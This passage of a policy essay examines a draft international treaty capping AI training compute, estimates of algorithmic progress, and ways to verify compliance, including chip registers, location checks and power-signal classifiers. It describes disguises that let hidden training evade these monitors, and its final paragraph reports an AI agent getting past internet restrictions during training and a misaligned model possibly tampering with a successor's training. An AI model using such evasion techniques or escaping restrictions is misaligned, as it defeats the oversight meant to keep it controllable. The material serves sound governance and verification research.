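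Recent estimates of the rate are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about ninefold among models with the best algorithms, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures 16-fold to 60-fold for models released since 2023 and projects about twentyfold over the following year, well above the figure in MIRI's own draft. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range of twofold to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about threefold to fourfold.

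| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run matches after three years | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 8 × 10²⁴ today | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ today | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁷ today | 10²¹ |
| 20× (MIRI's later expectation) | 8 × 10²⁷ today | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

None of these rates is well established. MIRI's method gives estimates from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the result, but agreed that threefold was too low for what MIRI was measuring, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less computation. That speed matters most for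 a limit set below the current frontier, because models above the limit already exist and can help train smaller ones. In an early example that Ho cites, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

A hold might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of improvements may have cut the compute needed by a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, capping the size of runs would remove some of it. However, the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, and did not test the effect of better data. The paper therefore offers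 some hope, but only weak evidence, that the threefold figure is not too low under a hold.

Lowering the limits as algorithms improve would eventually extend the agreement to home computers. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years to give the same protection. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so 0.6 of one is roughly two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or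 roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another such idea could arrive with little warning.

Some progress would continue despite a ban, so the draft lets the technical body revise the limits. The body can test models from the monitored band to see what a given amount of training now achieves. In an emergency, its head can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. China or the United States could therefore block a lower limit by withholding consent. The limit would stay the same while the capability it permits kept rising, so a deadlock would favour whichever state wants looser rules.

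### Is computation the right thing to limit?

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A large model for steering cars may be harmless, while a small one trained on the right data could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a rule that applies only after training may come too late. Operations, by contrast, are easy to define and count in advance. The exceptions for safe applications cover some harmless large models, and the tests in the monitored band may catch some dangerous small ones. Below 10²² FLOP, the draft relies on models remaining harmless.

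The draft agreement is weaker on improvements made after training, which are growing in importance. Developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computation while it works on a problem, and a limit on training does not count that computation. The draft's list of approved techniques also leaves out prompting, which can draw new abilities from an old model without changing it. Scher and colleagues accept that this trend could undermine their plan if states wait too long. They wrote in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, and that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

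That assumption is now less secure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI is making the contributors more productive. Writing software is only part of AI research, but an agreement signed today would probably need rules on what existing models may do as well as which new ones developers may train.

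### The earlier compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI's draft did, calling it a "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10²¹ FLOP and that threshold, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and security rules. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it took.

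The two drafts treat existing models very differently. Miotti's draft would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the ceiling. Few models were that large in 2023, but the same rule would now ban most of the leading systems people use. MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running, which makes it much easier to accept but leaves capable models in circulation.

Miotti recognised that better algorithms would weaken the cap, and called the thresholds "imperfect proxies". The treaty therefore requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Because the treaty does not restrict research, the parties would have to keep lowering the limits as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limits would have to fall by a factor of ten at every annual meeting. The treaty also leaves the inspection protocol and the international agency to later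 negotiations. States could sign it sooner than MIRI's, but they would be promising to negotiate much of what MIRI's draft already specifies.

### From a signature to a binding rule

A treaty binds a state only after the state consents to it, usually by ratifying it at home after signing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state must then carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after two states have ratified it. MIRI's draft refers to its entry into force but has no article on how states ratify it.

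By default, an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Under MIRI's draft, amendments take effect for all parties once the Executive Council agrees. A country such as India or France would be consenting in advance to whatever changes the United States and China later agreed on, with withdrawal as its main protection.

Taiwan, home to TSMC, is a special case because many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

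A treaty between states does not by itself make it a crime for a company to start a large training run, so each government has to pass laws that do. The United States did this for chemical weapons with an implementation act in 1998, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. MIRI's draft requires every party to set penalties for banned research and give a domestic agency the power to impose them. If the American government had to take over private chips, it could use eminent domain, provided that it compensated the owners. *Taking control* (2023), a companion to Miotti's treaty, proposes starting with domestic law instead. The United States and Britain would cap training at home, and the first to do so would then draft the treaty.

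The research restrictions would be the hardest part to put into American law. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this kind of secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question in a field where researchers have long published openly, and the courts could strike it down even if the government had signed the agreement in good faith.

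### Would the agreement concentrate power?

Many people object to giving any international body this much control. Under MIRI's draft, officials would know where nearly all large clusters are and could refuse any sizeable training run. They could also interview AI researchers, track where those researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

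They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict some research. To limit abuse, they would define the new powers narrowly, share control between countries and make the process transparent.

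*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the milder rules in Plan A on similar grounds. Chip factories and large buyers would register with the government and accept inspections, much as food producers do. This is a good argument for registering chips and for most of what MIRI's draft would require of data centres, but a much weaker one for monitoring individual scientists, which few industries require. The comparison with a company-owned superintelligence also persuades only people who expect one fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see little reason to accept a new system of surveillance.

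Some critics worry more about the states that would give up power. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, but they think American leaders would accept this if they took the risk of extinction seriously.

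The two-member council raises a separate problem of fairness. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among elected states. Most decisions need only a majority. This gives smaller countries real influence, but the United States or China could lose a vote on its own data centres, which neither is likely to accept. The later draft gives both a veto, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them and that a small council can act quickly.

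The veto protects the United States and China from each other, but it gives everyone else little protection from either. If Brazil suspected China of running a secret project, it could complain to the Executive Council, but the council could not find a violation unless China agreed. The same would be true of a complaint against the United States. An independent panel could at least hear such complaints and publish its findings, even if the two powers kept their veto over what happened next.

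## Finding the chips and checking their use

MIRI's draft limits both training runs and unmonitored clusters, so its inspectors would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips and work out what those chips are doing. Failing at either task could let a banned training run go undetected. For example, an accurate log from a declared facility would not reveal training at another facility that the state never declared.

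In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey methods that inspectors might use for three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the model being evaluated is the one a developer trained or deployed. They assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. Good verification should make cheating far harder, for example by making a banned run take more than a hundred times as long.

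*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways a state could cheat. It could lie about a job it has declared, describe the job truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, run an undeclared job in a declared facility, or build an undeclared facility. A rational state would choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch, so a regime is roughly as good as its weakest check. The analysis covers violations that use thousands of chips for several months. The 16-chip line in MIRI's draft is far lower, so a regime that worked as Baker and colleagues hope could still miss violations of that draft.

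### Balancing the books

New chips are relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors can therefore compare a factory's reported output with the memory delivered to it. Each state would also declare where its existing chips are. Inspectors would visit those sites, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips afterwards.

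With those records, inspectors can draw up a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips retired

Here is an invented example, in which each margin of error covers 95 percent of the likely values.

| | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 10,000,000 | ± 50,000 |
| In declared facilities | 9,700,000 | ± 20,000 |
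| Retired | 260,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Missing | 40,000 | ± 62,000 |

The last margin is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others, which is the right way to combine independent errors. The true number of missing chips could then be anything from zero to about 102,000. The inspectors cannot tell from the balance alone whether a few warehouses kept poor records or somebody has a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips. If the errors were deliberate, a cheat would push them all in the same direction. The margins would then add up directly, and as many as 140,000 chips could be missing.

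To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the inspectors would need a combined error below 0.1 percent of all chips ever made. For a cluster of 16 chips, the error would have to be less than two in a million. A material balance can therefore limit how large a hidden cluster could be, but it can't rule out small ones.

Current records of who owns frontier AI chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data from 2025. Epoch AI put the number of these chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

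Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking just for very large data centres. Governments with access to sales and customs records should be able to locate many more than researchers using public sources.

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the number of missing chips stops growing, and all the missing ones were bought before the agreement. This is a strong argument for starting a register now, whether or not a hold follows, because every year without one adds chips that inspectors would later have to trace from old paperwork.

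### Looking for what the books miss

The usual way to search for an undeclared data centre is to look for its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, typically removed by large water-cooled plants or rows of cooling towers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling equipment stands out in satellite images.

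A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled machines of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single open-source project with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

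Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so checking them all is feasible. To find one that draws a tenth of a megawatt, inspectors would have to search among millions of ordinary business customers. They would also need the local utility's cooperation, while satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission.

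These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with deliberate concealment, inspectors could not confidently rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit, as these times show for chips working at the rate assumed earlier for an H100:

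| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 months |

MIRI's draft sets the lower limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten find the higher one, a ban at 10²⁷, in Aguirre's proposal and in the 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*. Satellites are nearly useless for enforcing the lower limit, because a cluster too small for them to detect could exceed it within a month. They would be a real help with the higher limit, at least until better algorithms made a much smaller run just as dangerous. A stricter limit gives more protection against new algorithms but is harder to verify, which is why MIRI's draft relies so heavily on tracking chips.

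People may notice activity that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres. A whistleblower programme would let employees see in confidence what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and perhaps earn a reward for reporting a violation. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without the other state's consent. These methods work less well if a government restricts a secret project to a few loyal people, and there would be fewer potential witnesses if AI agents took over engineering work.

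A tip or a suspicious picture is rarely proof, so someone has to inspect the site. A challenge inspection lets one party demand access to another's site at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections, but inspectors still need to know where the site is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification can rely heavily on searching for secret data centres, and would rather keep track of the chips so that few go missing.

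### Smuggling and chips that report where they are

American export controls offer a rough test of how well a government can track chips after they are sold, and the results are not encouraging. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which defendants allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Resale is not necessarily smuggling, but it can quickly make a seller's records out of date.

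American officials also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 1 December the company announced new senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

At around $30,000 per H100, $300 million buys about 10,000 chips. The known smuggling cases therefore involve quantities close to the number below which a data centre is hard to see from space. Under an international agreement, unlike under export controls, inspectors could work in the receiving country, and its government would have promised to help them. But a government that was itself cheating could protect the smugglers.

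One response is to make chips report their own location. Servers at known places send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region without showing an inspector what the chip is computing.

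The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a determined government. A chip that is offline cannot respond, although the lack of a response could prompt an inspection.

Location checks have become a key proposal for enforcing the export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them for advanced chips. By 12 November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had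 called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

A location system built for export controls would be a useful start for an international agreement, but it would need changes. Chinese officials would have to trust that an American company's tracking feature did only what it was supposed to do, and American officials would need the same confidence in Huawei's chips.

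### Telling training from other work

Most of the chips that inspectors find should be running inference, which means using a finished model to answer users, and a hold would allow this to continue. Training has a different physical pattern. The chips repeatedly process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model's internal settings. In a large run, each cycle takes about a second, and the power demand rises and falls with it.

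An inspector can learn something about what a chip is doing from its electricity supply, without access to the operator's code, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Confidentiality is not perfect, though, because researchers have reconstructed details of AI models from similar physical signals.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had yet systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, such as temperature, memory use and power. Their classifier was correct about 98 percent of the time, but caught only 43 percent of the hardest disguised cases. The larger problem for a treaty is that the operator's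 own software delivers the readings and could falsify them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, testing each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. These classifiers detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixes small updates into ordinary inference, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule designed to spot the updates raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises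 also slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent.

Metering a whole building's power would be much easier than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this approach in simulation. The speed of a real training run drifts, so a simple search for a fixed rhythm fails, and the paper instead uses a method from sonar for tracking a drifting signal. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Only one of eight disguises worked well. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of those runs over a whole day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computation. All the power data came from a simulated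 data centre, so the method has not yet been tested on a real one.

These classifiers look for training, but Scher and Thiergart had suggested looking for any departure from approved work. An inspector would briefly review the code, record the chip's power pattern while it ran the declared work, and later raise an alarm if the pattern changed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200, using a monitor built only from data on declared work, with no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

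One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip. If 10,000 chips each had such a monitor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the readings, but Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips at once. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million parameters (adjustable settings), and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

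The most worrying result is that if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the baseline, the monitor may later miss hidden training without raising any unusual alarms. A baseline that leaves out some permitted work is easier to notice, because the monitor usually raises constant alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then regularly test the monitor with known examples of training, including ones that closely resemble the permitted work.

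### Recomputing the log and accounting for the hours

A pattern in the power supply can suggest that a job was inference, but it cannot show which model ran or whether the operator described the job truthfully. Checking that requires repeating some of the work. The operator logs every job in enough detail to rerun it. Inspectors pick segments at random, recompute them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1 percent of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment.

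In principle, the inspectors learn only whether the results match, because the code and the model never leave the trusted data centre. But Scher and Thiergart think a government might consider this code as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Building a computer cluster that both the United States and China trust would be difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and run the machines while the other side controls everything that leaves the building. Repeated runs may also match only approximately. Inspectors need additional tests because a dishonest operator might fabricate a plausible record of work that never took place.

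Recomputation can show that the logged work is real, but the log might still be incomplete, so inspectors also have to account for all the time that every chip was available. A hypothetical facility with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 7 million chip-hours of logged work and 100,000 idle chip-hours, another 100,000, or 1.4 percent of the total, remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the draft allows for post-training. Larger facilities have to keep the unexplained share smaller, because the same percentage at a site with 1.5 million chips would be enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the ceiling for a new model.

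Power meters might help to close the gap, because every operation uses energy:

total energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

A meter measures only total energy. The energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the same total could come from a little computation or a lot.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power meter might miss. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that could actually hide 0.41 of capacity.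 If inspectors can recompute the declared work under the same conditions, and the machine runs under several other restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059.

That is a great improvement, but not enough to enforce a strict limit. If the same bound applied to 10,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, 5.9 percent of their peak capacity over 30 days would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would need evidence beyond power readings and recomputation to rule out one banned training run a month.

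### Network traffic and the chips' own records

Large training runs usually require chips to exchange huge amounts of data. A network tap is a device that records a sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should produce. The traffic may include valuable secrets, so a secure processor would analyse it and report only discrepancies. Recording everything that passes between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the proprietary hardware next to them. Taps farther away are easier to install but record less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a version that fingerprints all the data entering or leaving a cluster and needs no processor that both sides trust. This would supply raw evidence about declared machines but would not help find undeclared ones.

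Inspectors could also limit network traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that pods would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would see cables, switches and camera footage, but none of the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment. However, the slow connections would hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and they would be less effective if new training methods need less communication. A pod of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, so the method would need either a higher ceiling on training compute or regular interruptions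 to catch long jobs.

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each result, confirming which model, code and data produced it. Confidential Computing, which several manufacturers already offer, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. This also serves Scher and Thiergart's third goal, since an inspector could test a model without receiving a copy, and the developer could not see the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

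Inspectors would rely on chips that the state under suspicion owns and may have made. Hardware security has a poor record even against attackers with small budgets. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies during 2024. Engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

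### Six layers of verification

Because each method has serious gaps, Baker and colleagues combine them into six layers. If fully developed, each layer would on its own address every way of cheating.

| Layer | What inspectors get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Signed records of what the chip computed | Chips may be insecure or made by the suspected state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
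| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings, checked against recomputed work | Imprecise, and dependent on trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

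The layers are most useful where they fail for different reasons. Sensors and network taps are separate from the AI chips, so they would still work if the suspected state had sabotaged the chips. On-chip records could supply the precision that sensors lack. The personnel layers also protect the technical ones. For example, changing an existing chip's design normally requires approval from several people, so a government that wanted to plant a weakness would create new potential witnesses.

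Baker and colleagues list satellite pictures, financial audits, cameras and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to the six layers. A cheat can get around each of these, but often only by involving more people. A data centre under the sea would be invisible to satellites, for example, but few companies know how to build one.

The six layers are probably not fully independent. A government that closely monitors its scientists weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit sources. The three technical layers all need secure processors that both sides have examined, so a flaw in a shared component could affect several of them. Two governments with little trust in each other might do better to think of the layers as two groups, one technical and one human, with some shared weaknesses within each.

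### How soon could inspectors start?

Because whistleblower programmes, for instance, need no new or complex technology, Baker and colleagues consider the personnel layers closest to ready. They expect a determined state to be able to evade the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and they do not attach dates to that work. Scher and Thiergart do give rough estimates, made in November 2024:

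| Measure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners; counting chips on site; satellite searches | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box with an existing AI chip | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 year to make and install |
| Location checks by response time | 2–4 years |
| Security functions built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |

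New chips would then take more than a year to become a large share of those in use. The estimates assume that governments support the work, so not everything in the table is two years closer than it was in 2024. The 2026 experiments made progress on sensors, but most involved a single chip or a simulation. In their paper on power meters, Kimpson and colleagues note that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's own counters do not yet exist.

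Political will can replace some of the missing technology. If a state lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres, count the chips and watch them on camera, the inspectors need fewer advanced sensors. Where they still can't establish what the chips are doing, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors then only have to confirm that they stay off. Switching chips off is the only method that already works on any chip, but it is extremely disruptive, because hospitals, companies and governments may depend on services running on them. If a hold began tomorrow, its members would probably have to choose between leaving many chips imperfectly checked and leaving them idle, though better technology would gradually ease that choice.

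### When the training is spread out

The methods described so far are easiest to apply if a large training run needs a large building. Decentralised training weakens that assumption, because groups of chips in different places each do part of the training and exchange updates over ordinary networks, ideally infrequently. Companies have good reasons to prefer one big site when training is legal, but a government hiding a run would accept some inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

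Distributed training weakens some verification methods more than others. Twenty sites with 500 chips each have the capacity of a 10,000-chip data centre, but each site needs only about half a megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably detect. Limits on network speed are much less effective if training needs little communication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers also become less accurate when a customer spreads training across several cloud providers, because no provider sees the whole job.

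Decentralised training does not affect the material balance, because ten thousand missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or twenty. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks on chips to keep working. A scattered project may even need more people to run it, which would mean more potential whistleblowers. Decentralisation therefore makes searching for buildings less useful and the chip register more important.

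Decentralised training also exposes a weakness in any rule that exempts small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain about 1,000 chips, and if they could cooperate efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The run would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but each cluster would be small enough to stay outside a declared facility. To catch this, governments would have to record who buys AI chips, even in small numbers, and notice when many small purchases lead to the same buyer. Consumer graphics cards would be harder still to track, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. If decentralised training on consumer cards became practical at a dangerous scale, counting AI chips alone would no longer be enough.

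## Checking approved training after scaling restarts

After scaling restarts, a very large training run is no longer a breach in itself. Inspectors have to find out whether anyone approved it, whether the developer is training the model it described, and whether the developer has met the approval's safety conditions.

Some methods that work during a hold become much less useful once scaling restarts. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference can't reveal a breach at a site where training is legal, and inspectors can no longer resort to having the chips switched off. They can still compare what the chips do with what the operator declared, but small discrepancies matter more. Suppose a developer has approval for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 29 days at the rate assumed earlier. If inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of that computation,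 the gap is 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as MIRI's draft would allow for an entire model. A gap of 0.1 percent is 10²³ FLOP, which is the draft's limit on post-training, and the developer could use it on the new frontier model.

Recomputing random parts of the run would narrow the gap, but detecting smaller amounts of false logging takes much more computing. Suppose inspectors divide the run into 30,000 segments of about 83 seconds each. If 1 percent of the logged segments are false, 300 random checks would probably find at least one. The same number of checks has only a 26 percent chance if 0.1 percent are false, and inspectors would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. They would then be recomputing a tenth of the run, and keeping pace with it would take about 10,000 chips in a data centre that both sides trust.

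A restart also makes some parts of verification easier, because a state that can get a large run approved has less reason to hide one, and a developer that wants permission has to supply the evidence itself. But undeclared sites are as hard to find as before, and they become more dangerous if somebody steals an approved model. A thousand hidden H100s would need about a month to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but only three days to give a stolen model 10²³ FLOP of post-training. A restart is still harder to verify than a hold, mainly because inspectors have to judge whether each run is safe.

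### One run, from application to release

MIRI's draft has rules for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and these rules could be a starting point for a regime covering larger runs. The draft bans larger runs unless the technical body makes an exception, so the last column of this table goes beyond what the draft proposes.

| Step | Rule in MIRI's summary of the draft | What a frontier run would also need |
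|---|---|---|
| Application | Code, data and estimated FLOP | A safety case for the training itself |
| Approval | Consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site | Written criteria and a deadline |
| Training | Monitoring, model data at chosen checkpoints, power to pause | Recomputed segments, and limits on what the model can reach |
| Evaluation | Optional tests, used to update the thresholds | Required tests on a model of proven identity |
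| Safety case | None | Review before training and again before use |
| Weights | Security standards for the facility | Protection against theft by a state |
| Deployment | None | Separate permission for internal use and for release |

Inspectors can check the run against the application. The estimated FLOP limits how much computation the chips may do, and the code and data allow inspectors to recompute parts of the work later. To protect the developer's secrets, the technical body's staff might examine the data in person at the training site, under supervision and with a log of their access.

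For a frontier model, the application would also have to cover what the model could do during training. The agent that got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September was still being trained. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, by Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's July break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor's training long before release. The risk also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use, which testing only the model cannot assess.

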